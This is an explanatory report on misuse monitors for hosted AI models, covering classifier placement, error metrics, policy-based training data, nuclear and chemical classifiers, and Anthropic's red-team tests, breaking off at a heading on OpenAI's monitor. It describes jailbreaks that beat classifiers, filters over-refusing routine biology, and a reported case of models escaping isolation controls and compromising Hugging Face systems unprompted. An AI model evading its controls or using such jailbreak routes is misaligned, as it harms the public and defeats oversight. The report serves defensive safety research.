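# Detecting Catastrophic Misuse in the Inputs and Outputs of AI Models

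## What a misuse monitor is and where it sits

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their most capable AI models on computers they control, and users reach those models over the internet. A misuse monitor is a separate program that the company runs alongside a model to check users' inputs and the model's responses for signs that a user wants help with something seriously harmful. It scores each exchange, which consists of an input and the response to it, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold the company has set. Depending on the system, the alert cuts off the response or queues the exchange for a person to read.

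All of this depends on the provider hosting the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, can run it on a private machine where the developer sees none of the traffic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, calls this a significant limit on efforts to detect AI-assisted cyberattacks. According to the report, the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The report also cites a survey of 375 specialised AI tools for biology, of which only 3% had any safeguards.

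### Which harms count as catastrophic

People misuse AI models for fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, and providers have rules against all of these. Catastrophic misuse is a narrower category. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium of leading developers, uses "misuse" only for severe, large-scale scenarios, such as the creation and deployment of a bioweapon. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It focuses mainly on people who do not work for a state.

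Companies' own safety policies draw roughly the same boundary. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member firm has published a framework that lists advanced cyber threats as a key risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers cyber offence and CBRN, as well as harmful manipulation and loss of control, which raise different problems. It also links these risks to the legal categories of "catastrophic risks" in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and "systemic risks" in the EU AI Act.

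The cyber part of the category is harder to define. Very few people have a legitimate reason to ask for a complete nerve agent recipe, but many have good reason to look for software vulnerabilities, because defenders need to find them to fix them. Security work is dual use, meaning it can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, and so is much of biology.

### Why providers added monitors

The essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes two ways to argue that a model is safe. A developer can show that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, or that it is safe even if it has them. For years developers relied on the first argument. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI stopped making it for biology, saying that their strongest models might substantially help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons. From then on, the case for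 releasing those models depended on the safeguards around them.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added safeguards without having found proof that their models were dangerous. According to Bengio and colleagues, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, it said its tests had produced no definitive evidence that the model had reached the relevant capability threshold, but it could not rule out that further tests would. OpenAI described its safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking as precautionary for much the same reason. Google DeepMind added mitigations after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early-warning alert for chemical and biological risk. Several developers included stronger input and output filters in their new protections.

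The evidence on biology that Bengio and colleagues collected, all from before December 2025, suggests that AI models can give real assistance, but it does not measure the risk well. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. One study compared people using an AI model without the relevant safeguards with people using only the internet, and found that the model helped substantially with tasks standing in for parts of bioweapon acquisition. Earlier studies of this type, which had few participants and used weaker models, found small effects or none. Researchers use stand-in tasks because the real ones could break national law or the weapons treaties. It also remains unclear how much equipment, materials and lack of practice would still hold back a novice with good instructions.

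There is more direct evidence for cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which one AI system found, without human help, 77% of the vulnerabilities the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 a developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion. Bengio and colleagues' finding that no AI system had carried out a complete real-world attack on its own is now out of date. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that in 2026 the company's models, running with reduced safeguards in an internal cybersecurity evaluation, got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, so this was not misuse by a user, but a model that can do this without being told to could presumably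 do it for a user who asked.

### The path of one request

When a user sends a question to a hosted model, the provider's servers receive the text, any attached files, and the earlier turns of the conversation. A monitor can read all of this before the model produces anything, so blocking the request at this point keeps the user from receiving any of the answer. But the input may be a poor guide to what the answer will contain. A short follow-up question can be harmless in one conversation and alarming in another.

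The model then splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long series of internal numbers, called activations, for each one. A probe, a small classifier that reads activations instead of text, can run at this stage. It adds little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

Next the model writes its response, one token at a time. Some models first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, which a monitor can also read. Many products stream the answer, showing each piece of text as the model produces it. A monitor can check the answer as it grows and stop it partway, but the user keeps whatever has already appeared on the screen. The provider could instead hold back the whole answer until the check finishes, but then every user waits longer, including the great majority who asked for nothing harmful. The advantage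 of checking at this stage is that the monitor can examine what the model actually gives the user. An exchange classifier also takes into account the input that produced the response.

A model working as an agent may also call tools, for example to run a program, search the web or send a message. A tool call is a written instruction, so a monitor can check it before it takes effect. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes monitors in which a second language model reviews the agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought, or both, and the system can block an action before it does damage. The paper focuses on agents that misbehave of their own accord, but the same check can catch an agent that is obeying a malicious user. When the tool runs on the user's own machine, as coding tools often do, the provider sees the instruction but only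 as much of the result as is sent back.

Finally, the provider stores a log of the exchange for as long as its privacy terms allow. A monitor that reads logs runs too late to block an answer, but it can examine a whole conversation at once, or weeks of activity on one account, and it can take longer because no one is waiting for the result.

### Blocking now and reviewing later

Monitors along this path can therefore do two different jobs, real-time blocking and later review. Real-time blocking has to decide within moments, based on what it has seen so far, and use little enough compute to run on all traffic. Later review can use slower models and human readers. Frontier Model Forum similarly separates automated classifiers on inputs and outputs from "abuse monitoring" of a user's behaviour over time. Real-time filters can block legitimate scientific questions, and they can miss a harmful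 project when each request looks innocent by itself. Abuse monitoring may detect the pattern across requests, but it is hard to define an abusive pattern without intruding on privacy or flagging ordinary research.

How useful a later review is depends on how quickly harm follows the model's answer. Building a biological weapon takes a long period of physical work, so a provider that spots the attempt a day late may still be able to close the account and alert the authorities. Working attack code, however, can do its damage within minutes.

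Organizations use the word "monitoring" differently. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists "blocking safeguards" and "monitoring" as separate layers, so monitoring there means watching without stopping anything. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the word more broadly, saying that monitoring can prevent harm by triggering either automated safeguards or human review. The broader sense is more useful for misuse because the same score can be used to trigger both.

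### Monitors and refusals

A chatbot will usually refuse to help a user with a weapon, and the refusal often comes from the model itself rather than a monitor. Developers train models to refuse by fine-tuning them on examples of good refusals and then rewarding the responses that human or AI raters prefer. This training changes the model's parameters, whereas a monitor operates outside the model and leaves them unchanged. Frontier Model Forum calls refusal training a model-level safeguard and monitoring a system-level one. GovAI makes the same distinction and groups monitoring with access control, which governs who may use a model.

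The separation matters because trained refusals fail in known ways. Refusal training changes how a model responds but leaves its underlying knowledge in place, so further fine-tuning can undo it. Jailbreaks, which are inputs written to bypass that training, sometimes work. A monitor gives the provider a second chance to catch the request and leaves a record of the attempt. The provider can also update a monitor within days without retraining the model. Bengio and colleagues call this layering "defence-in-depth". It works best when the layers fail on different cases, but a monitor that reads the same text as the model may miss the same disguised requests.

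Outsiders cannot easily tell the layers apart. *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, a blog post by the biology software company LatchBio, reports tests of how four providers' models handled biological questions. The models tended to refuse routine scientific questions more often than questions with a hidden biosecurity risk. The testers could not tell how much of this was due to classifiers and how much to other safeguards, because the providers do not publish how their systems fit together. A published refusal rate is therefore weak evidence about any particular monitor.

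### Known harms and unusual traffic

Developers can build a monitor in two basic ways. The usual way is to write down what counts as dangerous, then either train a classifier on labelled examples or give a language model the description and ask it to judge. The resulting monitor recognises content that resembles the description. The other way, anomaly detection, needs no labelled examples of the harm. The developer builds a statistical model of what users ordinarily do, and the monitor flags whatever departs from it.

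These methods make different mistakes. If a historian asks a model to translate tax records from medieval Georgian, an anomaly detector may well flag the request because it is so rare, while a classifier for weapons content would let it through. If an attacker's requests look just like the daily work of thousands of security engineers, an anomaly detector would miss them, but a classifier might catch them if its developers anticipated that type of attack. If they did not, because the technique is new or because no one on the team knew the field well enough, the classifier has nothing to match the requests against, and anomaly detection at least offers a way to notice that something has changed.

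Most deployed systems that providers describe as detecting misuse are classifiers for known harms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), for example, combines exchange classifiers with probes and tests the resulting system against people trying to extract detailed answers to a fixed set of CBRN questions. Bengio and colleagues describe cyber misuse classifiers that look for distinctive patterns such as requests to generate malware. Abuse monitoring over time usually belongs in this category too. A provider that searches for accounts that repeatedly probe for sensitive information has already described the behaviour it wants to find, although it examines whole accounts instead of single exchanges. One possible exception is the safety framework of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, which lists "behavioural anomaly detection" among its safeguards for models at the second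 of its four risk levels, though this is a commitment and not a measured result.

### Measuring a monitor's errors

Every monitor misses some harmful exchanges and flags some harmless ones. Five quantities describe how often it makes these mistakes. The table shows a hypothetical monitor's results on 1,000 exchanges, 20 of which were harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
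| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all traffic that is harmful (here 20 of 1,000, or 2%). It depends on the users, not the monitor. *Recall* is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags (18 of 20, or 90%). The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags (49 of 980, or 5%). The *flag rate* is the share of all traffic that it flags (67 of 1,000, or 6.7%). *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are harmful (18 of 67, or about 27%).

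A low false-positive rate doesn't guarantee high precision, though people often confuse the two. This monitor flags only one harmless exchange in twenty, yet nearly three out of four of its alerts are false alarms, because harmless exchanges are so much more common than harmful ones. With real traffic, where catastrophic misuse is far rarer than 2%, precision would be much lower at the same recall and false-positive rate. Plain accuracy, the share of all cases that a monitor gets right, is no help here, because a program that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate on these 1,000 exchanges.

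The five quantities also differ in how easily a provider can measure them. The provider can find the flag rate by counting alerts in live traffic. To estimate precision, reviewers have to read the 67 flagged exchanges. To measure recall on live traffic, someone would have to find the two harmful exchanges among the 933 that raised no alert, so developers usually measure it on test sets they have labelled themselves. A reported recall of 90% then means that the monitor caught 90% of the cases that the test set's builders thought to include and agreed were harmful.

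## Defining dangerous content and collecting labelled examples

To train a classifier, a developer needs many examples labelled harmful or harmless, and a written policy for labelling them. Developers of spam filters can collect real spam, but real attempts to build a weapon with a chatbot's help are far too rare to provide enough examples. Developers of misuse classifiers therefore write the policy first, then use it to create most of their harmful examples.

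### From a written policy to a trained classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for the predecessor of the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The policy, called a constitution, is a list of rules in ordinary English for what content is permitted and what is restricted. In the example from Anthropic's announcement of the method, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

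The published constitution covers chemical weapons, and its main rule combines a list of substances with a list of activities. The substances are the chemicals in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. The activities are acquiring a chemical, producing it, formulating it for use, and turning it into a deliverable weapon. Another rule restricts help with getting around export controls and suppliers' checks. Using the treaty's list means Anthropic doesn't have to decide substance by substance what counts as a chemical weapon. It still has to judge how much detail is too much, because the constitution counts "very basic or vague information" about chemical weapons as harmless.

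The harmless rules are much longer. They cover ordinary chemistry, such as fermentation and batteries, and ordinary requests that have nothing to do with chemistry. They also count phishing, counterfeiting and other crimes as harmless, because this classifier was built only to find chemical weapons content. Some entries put words from the harmful rules into innocent settings, such as purifying natural gas or developing release systems for a computer program. Presumably these entries keep the classifier from learning to treat "purify" or "release" by itself as a warning sign.

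Anthropic then used the rules to generate training data. A "helpful-only" model, one trained to answer without refusing, wrote queries for every category and then wrote harmful and harmless responses. A second language model removed any refusals, since refusals labelled "harmful" would train the classifier to treat them as harmful. The team expanded the set by translating the examples, paraphrasing them, changing the standing instructions that accompany a conversation, and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also added a fixed pool of benign queries from contractors, but used no real users' conversations. Finally, they fine-tuned language models on the whole collection.

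In this process, each example takes its label from the rule used to generate it, so nobody has to label examples one at a time. This lowers the cost of labelling and lets a developer respond to a new threat by editing a rule and generating more data. But any mistake in the policy, or in how the generating model applies it, carries over into the training set.

Sharma and colleagues found that more data and more kinds of variation generally made the classifiers more robust to jailbreaks. Including data from the harmless rules improved robustness by over 40% compared with a classifier trained without it, which still had the contractors' benign queries. Harmless examples help to catch harmful ones because developers set the threshold to keep false alarms below some limit. If the classifier is better at recognising harmless queries, the developer can lower the threshold and catch more attacks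 without exceeding that limit.

Harmless examples close to the boundary should be the most useful for training, but they are also the easiest to mislabel. Anthropic generated some of its data by automated red-teaming, in which one model writes attacks and benign queries that resemble them. This data had helped an earlier prototype, but the team left it out for the chemical weapons classifiers because the supposedly benign queries were so similar to the forbidden categories that they added noise. The team instead revised the rules that define harmless content, and found in preliminary experiments that adding categories the previous classifier had wrongly flagged could reduce false positives.

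The starting model also affects what a classifier treats as harmful. Classifiers built from a base model, which has only learned to predict text, did better than those built from a model already trained to refuse harmful requests. Sharma and colleagues think this is probably because the refusal-trained model has already learned a broader definition of harm. For example, it may treat all talk of explosives as dangerous when the constitution restricts only chemical weapons.

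A developer can also skip training and give the policy to a language model each time it classifies content. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard for this purpose. Policy changes then take effect at once, with no new examples. But according to OpenAI's technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still perform better, and a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks. Catastrophic misuse is surely one of those risks, but good labels for it are also the hardest to obtain.

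### Is it biology, or does it help build a weapon?

A policy can define dangerous content by topic or by harm. If the definition is a topic, such as virology, almost anyone can label examples, and they will mostly agree. But the resulting classifier will flag students, doctors and vaccine researchers, and it may miss a dangerous request that doesn't sound like virology. A harm policy covers exchanges that would help someone build a weapon, which is what the provider cares about, but applying it takes expertise, both from the people who write the examples and from the classifier. A labeller who does not recognise a crucial step will mark it harmless, and a classifier that cannot follow the science may still react to the vocabulary.

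The chemical weapons classifiers seem to have had this last problem. When Sharma and colleagues ran them on legitimate chemistry exam questions, they wrongly flagged 1.50% of those from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but 26.05% of those from GPQA, a much harder, graduate-level set. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the smaller ones couldn't interpret the questions well enough. The problem is milder in everyday use. Of 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs, the classifiers blocked 3.4% that the model had not refused. On a general sample of Anthropic's traffic, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

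*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested for the same confusion in biology, using 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 "red-team" tasks. The red-team tasks are worded unremarkably, and the hazard becomes clear only when someone analyses the attached data. One routine task involves designing molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the red-team tasks. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often, the same pattern that LatchBio's blog post reported. Most refusals came from the providers' filters. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%.

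Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters respond to surface wording. The evidence is good but not as strong as it looks from the figures. They chose routine tasks that often contain alarming words and wrote red-team tasks to avoid them, so a filter that relied even partly on wording was bound to do badly. They also point out that combinations that refused more of one set refused more of the other (a correlation of 0.91), but this would happen anyway if some providers were stricter than others. Several of the researchers work for LatchBio, which has a commercial interest in fewer refusals. Still, a filter that reliably judged harm would not have refused the antivenom type of task more often than the concealed hazards.

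Some newer schemes split the judgement into parts that are easier to label. *ChemGuard-MS* (2026) separates the action a user requests from the molecule involved. Its tests cover four separate tasks: identifying a compound, explaining what it does, helping to make or acquire it, and designing a similar one. *SciHazard* (2026) rates severity on two scales, one for how strictly international rules control the subject and one for the purpose of the request, from defensive work up to explicit weaponisation. Both resemble the substance-and-activity rule in Anthropic's constitution. Under all of these schemes, labellers answer questions from the text instead of guessing whether the user wants a weapon.

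The text of an exchange may still not be enough to determine what the provider should do. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts 542 biology prompts into three sets. Models should refuse 249 for all general users, because they concern the narrow band of knowledge most relevant to a catastrophe. Another 149 concern dual-use research, which models should refuse to discuss with the public but could discuss with verified scientists. The remaining 144 are harmless and include questions deliberately placed near the boundary. The correct label for the dual-use prompts depends on who is asking, which a classifier cannot determine from the exchange alone.

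The 52 models tested on these prompts refused some harmless requests and answered some dangerous ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the prompts it should have refused, the most of any model, but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Its wrong refusals were concentrated near the boundary between harmless and dangerous prompts. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a post from the non-profit where Marshall and colleagues work, argues that defining this boundary better would probably reduce the trade-off. Answering dangerous prompts was the more worrying error. On one theme in the most dangerous set, the majority of models answered every prompt, and even the four most cautious models answered many. Because companies with very different safeguards all missed this theme, the most likely explanation is that their policies don't mention it. Like other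 published refusal rates, though, these figures describe whole systems and not the classifiers alone.

### The nuclear weapons classifier

A company can hire chemists and virologists to write its policy, but governments classify much of the relevant knowledge about nuclear weapons, so Anthropic needed a government to tell it what to look for. In April 2024 it began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency within the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models, in what Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) described as a top secret environment. NNSA then drew up a list of indicators that separate conversations about developing weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let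 Anthropic see it, and Anthropic built a classifier from it. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the announcement on 21 August 2025.

NNSA and Anthropic were limited in what they could share to test the classifier, because NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic its users' conversations. So Anthropic generated new prompts from NNSA's examples, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. It ran the classifier on these prompts and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

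In this preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. This result is too weak to support Anthropic's suggestion that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. The three percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones if the total was a little over 300. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless nuclear conversations would still make no mistakes on 80 of them about one time in five. Harmful prompts are rare in real traffic, so even a 2% error rate could mean that most flags are false alarms. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the final figures come from prompts it had kept out of the refining cycle.

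When Anthropic deployed the classifier experimentally on a percentage of Claude conversations, it produced some false alarms. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing current events. A later step that summarised several flagged conversations together correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is a fairer test than the synthetic one, but the red-teamers were using deliberately concerning prompts. Anthropic hasn't published how many they sent, how many the classifier missed, or a detection rate for live traffic. Its page on its Genesis Mission partnership with the Department of Energy later listed the classifier among past projects, but newer results do not seem to be public.

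### Why good labels are scarce

The nuclear project had to deal with secrecy, privacy and a shortage of real cases, and the other domains have milder versions of the same problems. Synthetic examples make up for the shortage of real cases, but they tend to be clearer than what users write. Anthropic reported that real conversations in its nuclear tests often fell into grey areas that the synthetic prompts had not captured.

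The need for experts also limits how quickly labelled examples can be collected. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* that Anthropic has been recruiting analysts for nuclear, chemical and biological harm. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the BioTIER prompts by hand, and a prompt entered the set only after three rounds of review and a consensus. Requiring consensus gives clean labels, but it may also remove the disputed cases, which will be the hardest for a monitor to classify.

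In *CyberDualEval* (2026), three expert annotators placed items from a test of dual-use cyber risks on an ordered scale. Pairs of annotators chose the same band 52.5% of the time and were within one band of each other 86.8% of the time. Researchers usually report agreement as kappa, which is 0 when labellers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Here kappa was 0.651, with near misses counted as partial agreement. A classifier trained on one annotator's labels would therefore often seem wrong to another.

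Detailed criteria seem to help labellers agree. In *BioDisclose* (2026), people used a four-level scale to rate how much a biomedical answer discloses, and reached a kappa of 0.932. *SciHazard* reports a weighted kappa of 0.96 between a committee of language models and human experts, and every disagreement was between neighbouring levels. The statistics and scales differ, so these figures are not evidence that biology is easier to label than cyber. High agreement also shows only that the criteria are clear, because labellers who all apply the same mistaken rule will agree with each other.

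Despite its high agreement, *BioDisclose* found that the most consequential errors came at the line between background information and detailed disclosure. Some answers full of advanced terminology would not materially advance a dangerous project, while some short answers contain a few details that would. An automated grader found 91.1% of the answers that humans had placed at or above the detailed level, and 85.4% of the answers it placed there belonged there. Such a grader is useful for labelling at scale, but a training set labelled by it would contain many errors at this boundary.

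Developers also have to decide how much of a conversation each label covers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses one label for a whole exchange, which shows that something in it was harmful but not which part. This works better for a short question and answer than for a long coding session, where developers may need to label segments separately.

Finally, a good set of harmful examples is dangerous to publish because it could contain the instructions the monitor is meant to block. Wintermute and colleagues released two of their 107 tasks and restricted the rest. SecureBio gives BioTIER only to AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers, and Marshall and colleagues give only a code for the theme that most models missed. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their method to protect the system. These precautions are sensible, but they prevent most outsiders from checking whether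 the labels are right. Neither outside checks nor more expert labelling would settle every disagreement. For example, Wintermute and colleagues found no consensus among providers on how much research value to give up for safety.

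## Classifiers that read the text of prompts and answers

Once a developer has a policy and a set of labelled examples, it has to decide which text the classifier will read and when. The classifier is usually a language model, smaller than the one it monitors and fine-tuned to score how likely text is to be harmful. Its running cost depends mainly on its size and how many tokens it reads. A small classifier that reads only the user's question is cheap to run, but it can't catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question. A larger one that reads the whole conversation as the answer is generated can catch more, but the provider pays to run it on every request, including harmless ones.

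Much of the published evidence on these choices comes from Anthropic, which built several designs in turn and paid people to attack them.

### Separate classifiers for the input and the output

An input classifier reads the user's message, and usually the conversation before it, and gives one score before the model starts to answer. This is the simplest design and adds little computation, but the score can't take into account the model's answer, which might have been a refusal or a harmless overview. A low threshold therefore blocks many questions that would have had harmless answers, and a high one lets through requests whose purpose isn't obvious from the wording.

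A streaming output classifier scores an answer as the model writes it, updating the score as new text arrives. It has to catch a harmful answer before the user sees much of it, but the opening of a harmful answer often looks just like the opening of a harmless one. Each update is also another chance for a false alarm, because a single score above the threshold ends the answer, and a long, harmless answer can go through hundreds of updates.

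Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers system, from 2025, used one classifier for inputs and one for outputs. When the company later rebuilt this system as a baseline for *Constitutional Classifiers++*, it fine-tuned the input classifier from Claude Haiku 3.5, a small commercial model, and used an even smaller internal model for the output classifier.

### The 2025 results

Anthropic first tested a prototype by giving outside testers ten forbidden questions about CBRN weapons and offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten. According to Anthropic's announcement of the method, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying over two months, and none succeeded. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical. A monitor that blocks too much is harder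 to get past, so this result did not show that the method could work in a real product.

Anthropic then built a lighter version and tested it on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was too few to be statistically significant.

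Anthropic measured the fall from 86% to 4.4% on a fixed set of prompts. An attacker who gets blocked can change the prompt and try again, so a low success rate per attempt doesn't rule out eventual success.

A public challenge, held from 3 to 10 February 2025, tested the system against people who could adapt. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 people who passed at least the first question, and estimated that they spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so on the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. It paid the four $55,000 in total. (Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a later summary, places the universal jailbreak in a bug bounty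 programme, but the original announcement describes it as a result of the public challenge.)

Anthropic pointed out two ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in real use it could update them and investigate accounts that repeatedly set them off. Both points are fair, but the participants had only a week, and a determined group could spend much longer. The challenge showed that finding a universal jailbreak took a lot of work with the classifiers in place, but it did not show that the classifiers could stop attackers from finding one.

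### Reading the whole exchange

Anthropic kept testing the two-classifier design and found that some attacks got through because they looked harmful only when the input and output were read together.

These attacks also made the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond correctly. Its score fell to 32.3% under one attack of this general type and to 49% under another. Dangerous instructions obtained this way would therefore come from a much less reliable model. But the difference between the two scores is worrying because it suggests that attackers could find other methods that reduce accuracy less.

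Anthropic replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first scores the prompt, as an input classifier does. Then, as the model writes, it reads the answer in batches of tokens and scores each batch given the prompt and everything written so far. The classifier can use prompt caching, which saves its calculations on earlier text so that it processes only the new tokens. Rereading the whole conversation for every batch would be very slow. Anthropic found that it didn't need a new training method, because the classifier it had trained to read inputs also worked well on whole exchanges.

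Like the two classifiers it replaces, an exchange classifier can act before the answer starts or partway through it. It uses about 50% more compute than the two combined, mainly because it reads the output with a model the size of Haiku rather than a smaller one.

To find out whether the extra cost was worth it, Anthropic again paid people to attack the systems. The red-teamers received eight questions related to CBRN weapons and looked for one strategy that would work on all of them. A language model had written marking criteria for each question, based on answers from a model without safeguards. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as the unguarded model's answer did. Anthropic counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got harmful answers to more than five questions.

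This definition is fairly demanding. An attack that got full answers to five questions and none to the other three would not count, even though those five answers might be dangerous. The definition fits the threat Anthropic is most concerned about, in which someone with little expertise needs help with many steps of a long project. It fits less well for an expert attacker who is missing only one piece of information.

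Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the two-classifier system over 695,000 queries, or 0.01871 per thousand. They found 2 in the exchange classifier over 226,000 queries, or 0.00885 per thousand. The second rate is less than half the first, but with so few vulnerabilities, a gap this large in favour of the exchange classifier would appear about one time in four even if the two systems were equally robust. The systems also protected different models, though Anthropic doesn't think this affected the comparison much, because its earlier work found that robustness depends mostly on the classifiers.

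The exchange classifier also took longer to break on all eight questions. Four of the 13 vulnerabilities in the two-classifier system worked on all eight, and the red-teamers reported spending an average of 27 hours finding each of these four. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours. A single case can't establish much, but together with the clear reason to expect an improvement, the evidence favours the exchange classifier.

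### Using a cheap classifier to screen for a better one

Most traffic has nothing to do with weapons, so a provider wastes money if it runs its best classifier on everything. In a cascade, a small classifier reads every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger one, which decides whether to block. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because they don't affect the user. If it wrongly flags a chemistry student's question, the second stage reads the exchange and, if it judges correctly, lets it continue.

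Anthropic built a cascade from two exchange classifiers. The first stage checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the second. Anthropic fine-tuned the second stage from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the first from an internal model that cost about a third as much to run.

Suppose the first stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the second uses 3. Screening 100 exchanges then takes 100 units, and sending 10 of them to the second stage adds 30, for a total of 130. The first stage accounts for about 77% of that total, which matches Anthropic's figure. Running the second stage on all 100 exchanges would have taken 300 units.

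With these proportions, a better first-stage threshold would not save much. If only 5 exchanges in 100 went to the second stage, the total would fall from 130 units to 115. Halving the first stage's compute would cut the total to 80. The obvious next step was therefore a first stage that needs much less compute, and the final Constitutional Classifiers++ system uses a probe for this.

The table compares the three text-only systems. Anthropic set the computing overhead of the two-classifier system at 100 and measured the others against it.

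| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Relative computing overhead | Refusals in live traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 27.8 | 0.036% |

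The first system's overhead is set to 100 as a baseline, which doesn't mean that the system doubled the cost of running the model. If that system still added about 24% to the cost, as the 2025 version did, the cascade would add about 7%.

The cascade cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier, but most of the saving came from changes other than the two-stage design. Anthropic had also moved to newer models and made its software more efficient, so the second-stage classifier alone cost a third as much as the single exchange classifier. The two-stage design accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

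The cascade's vulnerability rate was almost the same as the exchange classifier's, but the two tests weren't identical. For the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave the red-teamers the old ones, with their marking schemes, to practise on. It also raised the top reward to $35,000 and shifted the payments towards attacks that worked on more questions. These changes probably made the red-teamers more effective, in which case the cascade is somewhat better than its rate suggests. However, the new questions may also have differed in difficulty from the old ones, which could have raised or lowered the rate.

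No red-teamer in the paid programme found an attack on the cascade that worked on all eight questions. But according to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The vulnerability rate is useful for comparing systems attacked by similar people, but it doesn't measure how long a system would withstand the best attackers.

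The second stage of a cascade never reads what the first stage misses, so the cascade's recall can't be higher than the first stage's. If the first stage caught 95% of harmful exchanges and the second caught 90% of those, the cascade would catch about 86%. Anthropic therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in its internal red-teaming data. This protects against attacks similar to those already collected, but a new kind of attack could get past the smaller first-stage model even if the larger one would have caught it.

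The software around the classifiers can fail too. During development, Anthropic found that bugs in its infrastructure could work as jailbreaks no matter how good the classifiers were. It recommends testing the system from end to end.

### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

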